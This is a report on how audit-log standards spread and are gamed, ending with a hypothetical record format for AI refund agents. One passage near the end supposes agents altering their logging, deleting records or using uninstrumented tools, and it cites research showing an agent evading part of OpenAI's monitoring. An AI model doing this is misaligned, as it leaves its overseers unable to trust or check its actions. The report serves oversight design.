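| Syslog | Administrators and device makers | Nobody | Everything after the priority and version | One character distinguished new messages from old | Private names with a company number | Forged messages; claims to comply with a document that had no requirements |
| OpenTelemetry | Companies that wanted to change vendors | Nobody | Prompts, tool arguments and results | Old names by default; sometimes both sets at once | Private names with a web domain; working groups | No documented cases |
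| Brokers' records | Regulators and investors | SEC | Most customers' personal details in the CAT | Locked storage, or an editable system with an audit trail | By changing the rules | Business on private phones |
| Drug laboratories | Firms that wanted to give up paper; patients | FDA | The reason for a change | Systems from before August 1997 could be exempt | – | Disabled audit trails; hidden test failures |
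| Hospital logs | Hospitals, through federal payments | ONC, over the software only | Whether someone typed or pasted a note | – | – | Many hospitals could delete or disable their logs |
| Truck logs | Other road users, in theory | FMCSA and roadside inspectors | Nothing the device records itself | Some trucks kept older recorders until 2019 | By changing the rules | Invented co-drivers; edited logs; false certification |
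| P3P | Web users; sites that wanted to set cookies | Internet Explorer | The whole compact policy | Browsers ignored codes they did not know | New codes | Meaningless and copied codes |
| Certificate Transparency | Owners of websites | Browsers | The timestamp's "extensions" field, in old logs | Chrome accepted old and new logs together | Through the "extensions" field | No clear cases |

### Who does the work and who benefits

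The Internet Architecture Board, a committee that advises the IETF, has studied why some protocols (sets of rules by which programs exchange messages) spread and others don't. *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008) draws on eight case studies, including the protocol behind the web. It concludes that what matters most at the start is that a protocol meets a real need and benefits early adopters before everyone else joins. Good technical design made little difference. WEP, an early form of Wi-Fi encryption, had serious flaws but spread anyway because each network's owner could turn it on without waiting for others.

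Adoption is also easiest when the organisations that have to make changes are the ones that benefit. Syslog fits this pattern because a printer maker could add it in a few lines of code and please its customers. The failure of signed syslog messages fits too, since the device maker would have done the work and an auditor would have got most of the benefit. Distributed tracing was of little use until many services supported it, so OpenTelemetry's founders had to make joining very easy.

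Certificate Transparency fits the rule only if avoiding a penalty counts as a benefit. Certificate authorities did the work and website owners got the benefit, but browsers threatened to reject unlogged certificates, so refusing would have hurt the authorities more than complying. *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* (Thaler, 2017) counts this kind of pressure, such as regulation, among the ways to make adoption worthwhile. But counting penalties makes the rule hard to refute, because after a success anyone can find some benefit or penalty that explains it. The rule is more useful when applied in advance. For example, designers should ask what a deployer gets for the extra work of signing its agent's requests.

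Thaler and Aboba write that a protocol can fail because developers don't implement it, operators don't turn it on, or nobody uses it for anything. Signed syslog failed because developers didn't implement it. Almost all hospitals ran audit logs, but the eight that investigators visited weren't using them to look for fraud. It can take five to ten years to tell whether a protocol has failed. OpenTelemetry's working group for AI started in April 2024, so patchy adoption of its conventions is not yet much evidence against them.

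A record-keeping standard can pass all three tests even when the records contain false information. Thaler and Aboba do not discuss this problem directly, but they do warn about protocols that are used for purposes their designers did not intend. Design decisions that suited the original purpose may be wrong for the new one, and popularity attracts attackers. Syslog's tolerance of missing values was fine for finding faults in a mail program but poor for investigating a break-in. Likewise, websites had little reason to send fake P3P codes until Internet Explorer began using the codes to block cookies. Deployers may report agent telemetry fairly honestly today partly because they collect it for their own use. They could become less honest if regulators start using it to fine companies.

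### Optional fields

*Design Considerations for Protocol Extensions* (Carpenter, Aboba and Cheshire, 2012) quotes the email standard's observation that "protocols with few options tend towards ubiquity", while those with many options become obscure. Syslog appears at first to contradict this, because nearly every field in its 2009 format is optional, yet syslog is ubiquitous.

The contradiction mostly comes from two meanings of "option". An optional feature makes work for developers, who may have to support several ways of doing the same thing. Reliable syslog had RAW and COOKED versions and Common Event Expression had several encodings, and neither standard spread. An optional field saves work because the sender can omit it. The old syslog format let senders omit almost everything, which helped it spread to devices whose makers would have refused more required fields.

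Engineers and investigators need different fields. Under the IETF's rule, which Carpenter and colleagues quote, a standard should use "must" only where programs need the requirement to work together, or to prevent harmful behaviour. Two programs can exchange a record of a flight booking without the traveller's instruction, so under the first test the instruction stays optional. The IETF also requires a program that supports an optional feature to work with one that doesn't. A missing field therefore causes no error, and nobody involved in the exchange has a reason to complain about it before an investigator arrives months later.

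Operators tend to record what they use themselves and often omit what mainly helps outsiders. Hospital logs are good evidence of this. They all recorded who made an entry, which helps staff catch colleagues snooping, but often did not record whether the text was pasted, which mainly helps people looking for false bills. Similarly, OpenTelemetry's agent conventions recommend recording token counts, which affect the operator's costs, but make recording the user's messages opt-in. Storage costs and privacy also explain that choice, so an empty field doesn't always mean that the operator is indifferent to outsiders. Operators also fill in fields that help investigators when they have their own use for them. For example, Anthropic's Cowork records whether a user approved an action, which a business customer also wants to know.

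One remedy is a profile, a document that tightens a standard for a particular use without changing the general standard. Carpenter and colleagues distinguish profiles that drop requirements, which can stop products working together, from those that turn "may" into "must", which can help. A profile for agents that spend money could require records to include the tool's result and any approval, while an agent that summarises news articles would follow only the general conventions. The IETF tries to avoid needing profiles because it wants products to work the same way everywhere. Uniformity matters less for records, since a program that doesn't need an extra field can ignore it. But someone, such as a regulator, an insurer or a large customer, still has to demand the profile.

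### Backward compatibility

When a new format can't work with the old one, Thaler says planners must choose between a "flag day", when everyone changes at once, and a period when both are in use. US regulators could set 12 June 2009 as the end of analogue television broadcasts, but nobody could have set such a date for every router and printer that sent syslog messages.

A long overlap also has drawbacks. People have to maintain both formats, and the longer the overlap lasts, the more equipment they add that uses the old one. In the extreme case of syslog, the old format is still common seventeen years after the IETF published the new one. OpenTelemetry's HTTP migration went better because the overlap could end with each library's next major version.

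Keeping two versions also gives dishonest people a choice. Thaler warns that an attacker can use the weaker of two protocols, or force others to use it by pretending not to understand the stronger one. Similarly, a company that would rather keep a vague log can continue sending the old format, and a laboratory that wants to avoid an audit trail can rely on printouts. Outsiders can't tell whether the reason is an old machine or something to hide. A standard for agents could reduce the problem by asking deployers to state why they still use an old version and when they expect to stop.

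Thaler writes that software can often translate differences in syntax seamlessly, but differences in meaning "almost never". For example, a program can easily rename `http.method` for ordinary requests, but a syslog relay that adds a year to an old message can't get the year from the message itself. The same problem would arise for agents if one version of a standard counted a standing permission as an approval and the next counted only a click at the time of purchase. No program could convert the old records unless they also included the kind of approval.

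#### When receivers accept anything

Much of the vagueness in syslog survived because receivers tolerated it, following the famous internet advice to "be conservative in what you send, and liberal in what you accept". Thomson and Schinazi (2023) argue in *Maintaining Robust Protocols* that this tolerance does harm over time. If receivers quietly accept a mistake, senders have no reason to fix it, and every new receiver has to accept it too. For instance, some web servers dropped the connection if a browser's opening message ended with an empty extension. So many servers had this fault that browser makers had to arrange their messages to avoid it.

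Thomson and Schinazi think protocols tend to settle into one of two stable conditions: either most receivers are strict and newcomers have to fix their errors, or most are tolerant and newcomers have to tolerate errors too. Syslog is clearly in the tolerant condition and Certificate Transparency in the strict one. Browsers rejected Cybertrust Japan's faulty certificates, for example.

Strictness is riskier for logs, though, because a receiver that discards a malformed record may destroy the only evidence of an attack. The developers of rsyslog expected people to ignore a draft rule to discard such messages. Router makers similarly departed from the standard for BGP, the protocol networks use to exchange routing information. The standard required routers to reset the connection when they received an invalid update, but many router makers chose a less disruptive response. The IETF eventually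 changed the standard to set out precise rules for each kind of error.

For agents, it would be sensible to keep every bad record, mark it as bad, and be strict about what happens next. For example, an airline could store a badly formed request but decline to sell the ticket. The IAB's approval of Thomson and Schinazi's advice was "broad but not unanimous", and they limit the advice to software that people can update. That excludes a printer from the 1990s, but deployers update their agents often, so they have less excuse for emitting bad records for years.

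A good transition plan, in Thaler's view, explains what people already use and why each of them would change. It also defines criteria for moving between phases and a way to measure progress. Without measurements of syslog's transition, it is hard to say when receivers could stop accepting the old format. An agent standard could put a version number in every record and retire old field names when they appeared in, say, fewer than 5% of new records for three months. Readers of old archives would need to understand those names for much longer.

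### Cheap extensions

The practice of marking private names with an "X", for "experimental" or "extension", dates back to a 1975 suggestion about file transfers. In email it produced headers such as `X-Priority`. *Deprecating the "X-" Prefix and Similar Constructs in Application Protocols* (Saint-Andre, Crocker and Nottingham, 2012) explains why the IETF gave it up. Useful private names became popular, and standards bodies then adopted them without the "X". Old programs recognized only the old name, so new programs had to support both, often permanently. Web software, for example, still had to treat `x-gzip` and `gzip` as the same thing.

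OpenTelemetry repeated part of this experience when companies came to rely on its "experimental" HTTP names. Saint-Andre and colleagues advise anyone creating a name to assume it might become a standard. If a name is likely to stay private, they suggest including the organisation's name or web domain, as OpenTelemetry now does.

This prevents two companies from using the same name for different things. Carpenter and colleagues give an example from DHCP, the protocol that gives computers their network addresses. If two workplaces use option number 62 for different purposes, a laptop may not work properly in both. ArcSight's numbered slots, such as `cs1`, have the same flaw.

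Unique names don't stop companies from using different names for the same thing, as with `execute_tool` and Claude Code's `claude_code.tool`. Carpenter and colleagues warn that making a protocol easy to extend can have the "perverse side effect" of making incompatible versions easy to create. This has happened in agent telemetry, where OpenInference, OpenLLMetry and Anthropic each add their own vocabulary to OpenTelemetry's traces.

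But if these companies had been unable to add their own fields to OpenTelemetry, some would probably have built separate formats, making their records even harder to compare. Thaler and Aboba found that extensibility contributed little to a protocol's initial success and mattered more once people wanted to use the protocol for new purposes. Syslog's history supports this finding. It spread for decades before it had any formal way to add fields, although its free text could hold anything. Easy extension seems to help a standard keep vendors more than it helps attract them.

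#### Getting from private names to shared ones

The split can shrink if popular private names are easy to add to the shared vocabulary. Carpenter and colleagues note that when registration takes too long, people give up and take a name or number that looks free. The official register then no longer matches what people use. Every shared name in syslog required full IETF review, which may be one reason people put JSON in the free text instead.

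Saint-Andre and colleagues recommend simple registration rules and, where useful, a separate register for provisional names. An agent standard could let anyone add a field to such a register with a definition and an example, without waiting for approval. Two airlines would then be more likely to notice that they had both invented a field for refunds. Someone would have to check the definitions before merging the names, because one airline might call a fare refundable even if it kept a 50-euro fee, while the other might not. Saint-Andre and colleagues warn that a name's meaning often changes slightly when the name becomes a standard, and that treating the old and new versions as identical can cause faults.

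#### Extension points that nobody uses

An extension mechanism can stop working if nobody uses it. *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms* (Thomson and Pauly, 2021) explains that developers can get the code for an unused field wrong without noticing until somebody puts a value in it. Cybertrust Japan made this kind of mistake with Certificate Transparency's "extensions" field.

The best protection is regular use. Email programs constantly receive headers they don't recognise, so they have to be able to ignore them. Where real use is rare, some protocols use "grease", reserved values with no meaning that are sent to make sure the other side can handle unknown ones. Thomson and Pauly say grease has found some faults in TLS but has not been proven effective more generally.

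A deployer could test agent records the same way, by adding a meaningless field to one span in a thousand and checking whether it reaches storage. If it doesn't, an intermediate program is probably deleting fields it doesn't recognize, and real extensions would be lost too. Internet telephone systems already have this problem. Some of their intermediate machines don't pass on unfamiliar headers, so new features stay unavailable until somebody updates those machines.

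Software can safely ignore unknown additions if it still checks for the required parts. Internet Explorer did not make that check when it read Facebook's `HONK` policy, so the case is not a warning against tolerating unknown values.

### Four kinds of gaming and what works against them

The cheating in these cases falls into four kinds, and some schemes combine several. For example, a truck-log provider that erases driving time both records false values and breaks its promise that the device meets the rules.

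| Kind of gaming | Example | Countermeasure with the best support |
|---|---|---|
| Moving activity off the record | Brokers' business on WhatsApp | Get a record of the same event from another party |
| Switching off the recording | Laboratories' disabled audit trails | Log the switching, and compare with a record kept elsewhere |
| Recording false values | Invented co-drivers | Take values from a source that doesn't gain by lying, and check them against independent records |
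| Claiming conformity without a check | Self-certified truck logs | Have somebody else test the product or record, with the power to refuse it |

When a broker or an AI agent moves activity off the record, the other party's records may still show it. The Consolidated Audit Trail requires both firms to report each order passed between them. Similarly, an airline's records could show bookings that an AI travel agent made through an uninstrumented browser. This method fails when both parties want secrecy, as two traders sharing confidential information would. Lower penalties for firms that report themselves may then be the best available tool, though it is unclear how many brokers came forward because of the SEC's discounts.

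**Switching off the recording.** Numbering the records helps only if the numbering continues across a restart. In Gerhards's syslog standard, the optional sequence number goes back to 1 whenever the logging program starts. If the last message before a restart is number 500 and the next is number 1, a reader can't tell whether there were forty more messages in between. The separate restart counter in signed syslog would show that the program had stopped, but not what happened while it was off. An investigator can learn that only from something that kept running, which is why FDA inspectors find instrument logs and shipping records useful. Recording by default also helps prevent gaps caused by neglect, and requiring someone to read the records makes it more likely that a gap will be questioned.

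**Recording false values.** A record can be valid in every field and still describe something that never happened. Gerhards gives the example of an attacker who copies a machine's routine messages, removes the machine, and resends the messages with new times, so that administrators see what looks like normal activity. Signatures can stop an outsider from changing the times, but not an owner who has the signing key. Taking driving time from a truck's engine makes logs harder to fake, but it hasn't stopped people from inventing co-drivers. Comparisons with independent records have exposed some careless forgeries, such as the laboratories whose paperwork didn't agree, but it is impossible to know how many careful ones passed.

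The cases differ in whether and when anyone checks a claim of conformity. The evidence is strongest for Certificate Transparency. Browsers catch a faulty certificate when someone visits the site, whereas US truck regulators have often removed self-certified devices only after carriers had installed them. Canada requires independent certification, so comparing cheating there and in the US would be a useful way to measure how much outside testing helps. A check also has to cover something that matters, and a grammar test for P3P codes would not have done so.

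Certificate Transparency is the only case in which a countermeasure clearly changed a whole industry's behavior. The evidence for the others mostly shows how investigators caught, or could have caught, particular cheats. This evidence is a good reason to try these measures on agents, but a weak basis for predicting how much cheating they would prevent.

### The limits of the comparison

These cases are not a random sample. They left behind rules, court settlements, surveys and public arguments, which makes them easier to study than a logging standard that three companies tried and abandoned. Successful gaming is probably missing too, because undetected forgeries don't get written up. The cases can therefore show that something is possible and how it happened, but not how often it happens.

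Thaler and Aboba's general advice has a similar weakness. They say they could have included many other case studies and chose a sample "sufficient to justify the conclusions". Most of the cases here fit those conclusions and give them some independent support, but these cases weren't chosen to test the conclusions either.

Mandates and voluntary formats also differ in ways that make the "gamed" column of the first table misleading. Brokers who moved conversations to WhatsApp broke a rule, and the SEC went looking for them. Leaving an opt-in field empty breaks no rule, and no agency is searching for deployers that fill theirs in falsely. OpenTelemetry may have no documented gaming only because there has been little to gain and nobody has been checking. A mandate can also require a company to record all its business, while OpenTelemetry can define what a record of a tool call looks like but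 can't require anyone to instrument the tool.

Most advice on protocols assumes that both sides want to communicate. Thomson and Pauly acknowledge that the problems they discuss come mainly from mistakes and neglect, and that their remedies assume nobody is deliberately preventing change. But a deployer under investigation may be happy for its records to be unreadable.

A faulty web server can lose its log, but it doesn't plan ways to avoid being logged, so the older cases offer little guidance on agents that might. An AI agent that can run commands and edit files may be able to change its logging settings, delete records or use a tool that nobody instrumented. It could do so without intending to deceive anyone. For example, an agent asked to free up disk space might delete a large folder of logs because that is the quickest way. METR's researchers found several ways for an agent to avoid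 part of OpenAI's monitoring, so the problem isn't confined to badly run companies.

An agent is most like the people in these cases who could alter their own records. The FDA advises separating a laboratory's system administrator from its record-keepers. For an agent, this would mean that its permissions don't extend to its own log, and that a separate program or the airline writes the important entries. The comparison doesn't hold for punishment, because fines and the prospect of a smaller fine for confessing can influence a broker, but an agent has no money or licence to lose. Any penalty has to fall on the deployer, which may not know that its agent has removed anything.

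## A worked agent record

A small record format for one type of agent shows how these design choices work together. The example is hypothetical, including the shop, the agents and every field name that starts with `audit.`.

An online shoe shop uses AI agents to handle complaints. The agents can refund customers through an outside payment service, but any refund above 100 euros needs an employee's approval. A customer writes that her boots arrived with a split sole. One agent sorts the complaint and starts a second agent, which gets an employee's approval and refunds her 140 euros.

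### Eight required fields

The format is a profile for agents that move money. It builds on OpenTelemetry's conventions and requires eight fields in every record:

| Field | Value in the example | Reason for requiring it |
|---|---|---|
| `audit.version` | `1.0` | Programs can tell old records from new ones, as syslog receivers do |
| `audit.sequence` | `w3-48211` | A gap in the numbers shows that a record is missing |
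| `audit.deployer` | `Example Shoes Ltd` | OpenTelemetry has no field for the responsible firm |
| `gen_ai.agent.id` | `refund-agent-7` | One firm may run many agents |
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | `issue_refund` | OpenTelemetry only recommends this field |
| `audit.outcome` | `completed` | An attempted refund is different from a finished one |
| `audit.approval` | `person` | Without it, a missing approver could mean several things |
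| `audit.handoff.id` | `h-701` | The payment service logs the same value, as two brokers do with a routing ID |

The sequence number starts with `w3` because the shop runs several copies of its software, and each copy keeps its own count. The count continues after a restart, unlike the one in the 2009 syslog format.

The outcome can be `attempted`, `blocked`, `completed`, `failed` or `unknown`. The software writes one record before it calls the payment service and another afterwards. It gives the two records different outcomes to avoid the double counting that Sharif's format allows. If the payment service never replies, the second record has the outcome `unknown`.

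Three more fields are conditional:

- `audit.amount` (`140.00 EUR`), if money moves
- `audit.approver` (`staff-31`), if the approval came from a person
- `audit.parent_agent` (`triage-agent-2`), if another agent started this one

The approval field can also be `standing`, for a permission that someone gave in advance, or `none`. A reader who sees `none` knows why there is no approver, and a record with `person` but no approver is clearly faulty. A missing parent agent is harder to interpret. A ninth required field could make the meaning clear, but the trace usually shows which agent started which.

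Under Nian and colleagues' proposition, checking a refund against the 100-euro rule would require fields for the tool, the amount and the kind of approval.

The shop also adds a private field, `com.example.refund.reason`, with the value `damaged_goods`, because it wants to claim the money back from the boots' manufacturer. It has its own reason to fill in most of the required fields honestly, since its accountants have to match refunds to payments.

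### The record as a span

SCALE's *Your Telemetry Has a Story* (2026), a conference talk, shows a web request written as an OpenTelemetry span in JSON. In the same layout, the refund would look like this, with most of its fields left out:

```
{
  "traceId": "9f2c41d07be84a6683a5e0c71d24fb90",
  "spanId": "a41e77c2035bd968",
  "parentSpanId": "6d08f3b19ce2457a",
  "name": "execute_tool issue_refund",
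  "startTimeUnixNano": "1793614500000000000",
  "endTimeUnixNano": "1793614501200000000",
  "attributes": [
    { "key": "audit.version", "value": { "stringValue": "1.0" } },
    { "key": "audit.outcome", "value": { "stringValue": "completed" } },
    ...
  ]
}
```

The two times are in billionths of a second since the start of 1970, so this refund took 1.2 seconds. The format doesn't need fields for the times and identifiers because the span already contains them.

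A program normally sends a span only after the step has finished, so if it crashed during the refund, the span might never be sent. The shop therefore sends the `attempted` record as a log entry, with the same trace and span identifiers, and waits until the entry is safely stored before calling the payment service.

Each refund also needs its own span. OpenTelemetry lets programs attach small events to a span, but it limits how many each span keeps. *Observability Fidelity Calibration* describes a test in which the default settings kept exactly 128 events per span when the program produced 500 or 1,000. Raising the limit fixed the problem, but a shop that didn't know about it and recorded 500 refunds as events on one span would have lost 372 of them.

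### Renaming a field

Suppose the people who maintain the format decide to rename `audit.deployer`, because EU law uses "deployer" in a slightly different sense. The new name is `audit.responsible_party`. For a year, every record carries both:

```
audit.version            = 1.1
audit.deployer           = Example Shoes Ltd
audit.responsible_party  = Example Shoes Ltd
```

Two programs read these records. An auditor's old program recognizes only the first name, while a regulator's new one uses the second when it is available and has a list of past name changes.

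| Version | Name in the record | Old program | New program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Old | Finds the firm | Checks the version and looks for the old name |
| 1.1 | Both | Finds the firm and ignores the new name | Finds the firm and ignores the old name |
| 2.0 | New | Rejects the record and reports an unknown version | Finds the firm |

Most importantly, a program written for version 1.0 must stop when it reaches a version 2.0 record. If it didn't check the version, a search for Example Shoes would return no new refunds, and the auditor might conclude that the shop had stopped giving any. The number before the dot changes only when an old program could misread the record, so the program can still accept version 1.1.

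Emitting both names introduces a new kind of error, because the two values can disagree. A program that checks records during the overlap should compare them and flag any difference.

Deciding when to drop the old name is also hard. During the overlap, almost every record contains the old name, so a rule such as "when fewer than 5% of new records use it" has to count only the records that lack the new one. This count shows whether senders have upgraded, but not whether the programs that read the records have. The archive's operators could log which field names searches use, then contact anyone who still relies on the old one.

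### How many refunds leave a usable trace

The refund may pass through ten programs between the customer's chat window and the bank. If each program passes on the trace identifier 95% of the time, and failures are independent, about 60% of the traces will be complete (0.95¹⁰, the same calculation as for the Consolidated Audit Trail). Random sampling loses even more. If the shop keeps a random 1% of its agents' runs and 20 runs are harmful, it has an 18% chance of keeping at least one of the harmful runs (1 − 0.99²⁰).

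The chance that the shop keeps a harmful run with an unbroken trace is only about 11%.

If failures were independent, each of the ten programs would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time for 95% of chains to arrive whole. But failures often aren't independent, because an old program may drop the identifier from every request of a particular type. If each program failed on 5% of requests, 95% of chains would arrive whole if the same requests failed at every program, but only half would if no request failed at more than one. The shop should therefore measure complete chains rather than multiply each program's success rate. OpsPilot rates broken links as a high priority because fixing one is usually a small configuration change.

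The handoff identifier is less likely to be lost because it only has to pass from the refund agent to the payment service. A reviewer can use it to match the two companies' records even if the trace breaks elsewhere.

A higher sampling rate would help somewhat. The shop would have to keep about 14% of runs for a 95% chance of catching at least one of the 20. That could be enough to discover a recurring fault, but not to settle a complaint about a single refund, because there would still be an 86% chance that the shop had discarded the trace.

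Practitioners on a panel that CNCF summarised recommend dropping routine successes and keeping every failure. This works well for web servers, where failures produce errors. But an agent may refund the wrong person without producing an error, and the rule would then treat the run as a routine success. A sampler that decides at the start of a run can't identify such cases either. OpenTelemetry lists the fields that should be available to it by then, including the operation and the model, but none of them shows that the agent will later refund somebody.

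Some events should therefore never be subject to sampling:

- actions that affect the outside world and are hard to undo, such as payments, messages and deletions
- approvals, refusals and blocked actions
- one agent starting another
- changes to permissions or to the logging itself

The shop can sample the rest, such as model calls and product searches in runs that ended without any of these events. It should keep or drop each run as a whole, since Gomez Blanco and Paixão Kröhling warn that inconsistent sampling can leave incomplete traces in storage.

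Sampling would also ruin the sequence numbers, because a record the shop discarded on purpose leaves the same gap as one it lost or hid. The panel also suggests saving money by merging identical log lines that arrive close together into one line with a count. But two identical refunds a second apart may well be an accidental double payment, so the shop should keep them as separate records.

### Checking the records against the payment service's log

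*The three questions every AI telemetry claim should survive*, a post by the software vendor Kovrr, asks who controls the program that writes the record, whether the record is complete or sampled, and whether it captures the attempt or the outcome. Typical agent telemetry does badly on all three. The refund format deals with the last two, but the shop still writes its own records, so a reviewer needs a copy held by someone else.

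The payment service has one. Suppose the reviewer gets its log for an hour in which the shop's records run from `w3-48210` to `w3-48216`, and matches the two by handoff identifier:

| Handoff | Shop's records | Payment service's log | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| `h-701` | 48210 attempted, 48211 completed, 140 euros | Paid, 140 euros | They match |
| `h-702` | 48212 attempted, 48213 completed, 35 euros | Declined | The shop recorded the wrong outcome |
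| `h-703` | None; 48214 and 48215 are missing | Paid, 90 euros | A refund has no record |
| `h-704` | 48216 attempted, 60 euros | Paid, 60 euros | The shop never recorded the result |

The second customer is probably still waiting for 35 euros that the shop believes it has paid. The danger with the fourth refund is that an agent that treats the payment as failed may send it again.

Comparing totals alone would miss some of this, because both companies might count four refunds if the shop had lost one record and duplicated another. Datadog checks the completeness of its own data by counting each identifier only once within a period. It also assigns items to periods using its own clock rather than its customers'. The reviewer can likewise use the payment service's clock for both logs. Otherwise a refund that one company logged at 10:59:59 and the other at 11:00:01 would appear to be missing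 from one log in each hour.

Sequence numbers give the reviewer a second test, which doesn't require the payment service's cooperation. But a missing record doesn't always leave a gap in the sequence. If someone deletes 48216 while it is the shop's latest record, no gap appears until the software writes the next one. And if an agent acts without calling the code that writes records, the action gets no number and leaves no gap. The payment service's log would expose both problems.

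#### When nothing arrives

OpenTelemetry's *When Missing Telemetry Is the Signal* (2026) describes a workflow in which every service is running and error rates are low, but one transfer between services silently drops events. The people using the results see nothing wrong. For the shop, an hour with no refund records could mean that nobody wanted a refund or that the records had stopped arriving.

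A heartbeat would help distinguish these cases. Each copy of the shop's software could send a short record every minute with its latest sequence number, even when no refunds took place. An hour with 60 heartbeats and an unchanged number was probably quiet, while an hour without heartbeats needs an explanation. The shop must also keep a list of the copies it runs, or it won't notice a copy that never reports. According to OpenTelemetry's *Internal telemetry*, the Collector already measures how long it has been running, and that measurement could serve as a heartbeat for that part of the system.

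Missing records often have innocent causes. Uptrace's *OpenTelemetry Troubleshooting* explains that OpenTelemetry's standard batch processor drops spans without raising an error when its queue fills up, so some records are lost under heavy load. Microsoft warns developers that Agent 365, its service for managing agents, can return a success code and still drop their telemetry, and tells them to check that their first runs appear.

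Software can count the records it drops. One of Microsoft's exporters counts the items it delivers, retries and drops, with a code for the reason. OpenTelemetry's libraries can report drops too, but OpenTelemetry's *Self-Observability Dashboard* notes that the feature is experimental and off by default. If such a counter showed that the shop dropped two records at the time of `h-703`, the reviewer could reasonably accept that nobody had hidden them.

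The 90-euro refund would still be a finding, because the shop's records don't show who approved it. The format should treat each missing record as a failure that the deployer has to explain. Otherwise, the shop would do better by losing the record of a bad refund than by keeping it. The review should also report the share of refunds with complete records, which here is two out of four, though only one of those two records is accurate.

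### Storage and privacy

The cost of keeping all this depends mostly on whether the shop also keeps the conversations. Suppose its agents handle a million refunds a month and it keeps everything for a year. Each refund produces two 2-kilobyte records. The agent calls a model ten times per run. The first call sends 20 kilobytes of instructions and messages, and each later call resends everything so far and adds 4 kilobytes, for a total of 380 kilobytes. Storing each message only once would take 56 kilobytes.

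Plain cloud storage has typically cost around 2 cents per gigabyte per month. Storage that lets engineers search every field quickly costs much more, and the last column is based on an assumed price of $1 per gigabyte per month.

| What the shop keeps | Per refund | After a year | Monthly cost at $0.02 per GB | Monthly cost at $1 per GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit records | 4 KB | 48 GB | $1 | $48 |
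| Audit records and each message once | 60 KB | 720 GB | $14 | $720 |
| Audit records and the full input of every model call | 384 KB | 4,608 GB | $92 | $4,608 |

Even the most expensive option costs less than half a cent per refund. These figures exclude staff time and network charges, but storage costs alone are a weak reason to sample payments.

Privacy is a better reason to limit what the shop keeps. Someone who stole a year of audit records would learn the amounts and times of 12 million refunds, along with some employee numbers. If the thief also stole the conversations, they would have names, addresses and whatever else customers typed. If one customer in 200 included a card number or password, 60,000 conversations would contain one. Keeping the full input of every model call would also store up to ten copies of each secret, and the shop would have to find them all if a customer asked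 it to erase her data.

The records can contain sensitive data even when they leave out the conversations. *Where Sensitive Data Hides in OpenTelemetry Pipelines, and How to Find It* (Kröhling, 2026) lists passwords, access tokens, tax numbers and home addresses that OllyGarden's software found in its clients' telemetry. Much of this data was in fields that no developer had deliberately set. At one bank, a Java program was started with a password in its command line, and OpenTelemetry's Java instrumentation copied the whole line onto every span. These findings don't show how common the problem is in live systems, because most of the leaks came from test systems and OllyGarden sells tools for finding such leaks.

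Kröhling describes a company that used customers' phone numbers to identify money transfers, and the numbers ended up in its metrics. In the refund format, `audit.handoff.id` should therefore be a random value. In another of Kröhling's examples, spans contained web links that gave anyone who had them access to signed contracts for 15 minutes. If the shop stores conversations separately, its audit records should refer to them by an identifier that is useless without a login.

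The shop does need some of the conversations. The audit records show that an employee approved 140 euros for damaged goods, but not whether the customer had asked for a refund or what the agent told the employee. For runs that moved money, a sensible compromise is to keep each message once, in separate storage that only a few people can open, and delete it after the deadline for disputes. The shop can keep the audit records longer because they reveal much less about customers.
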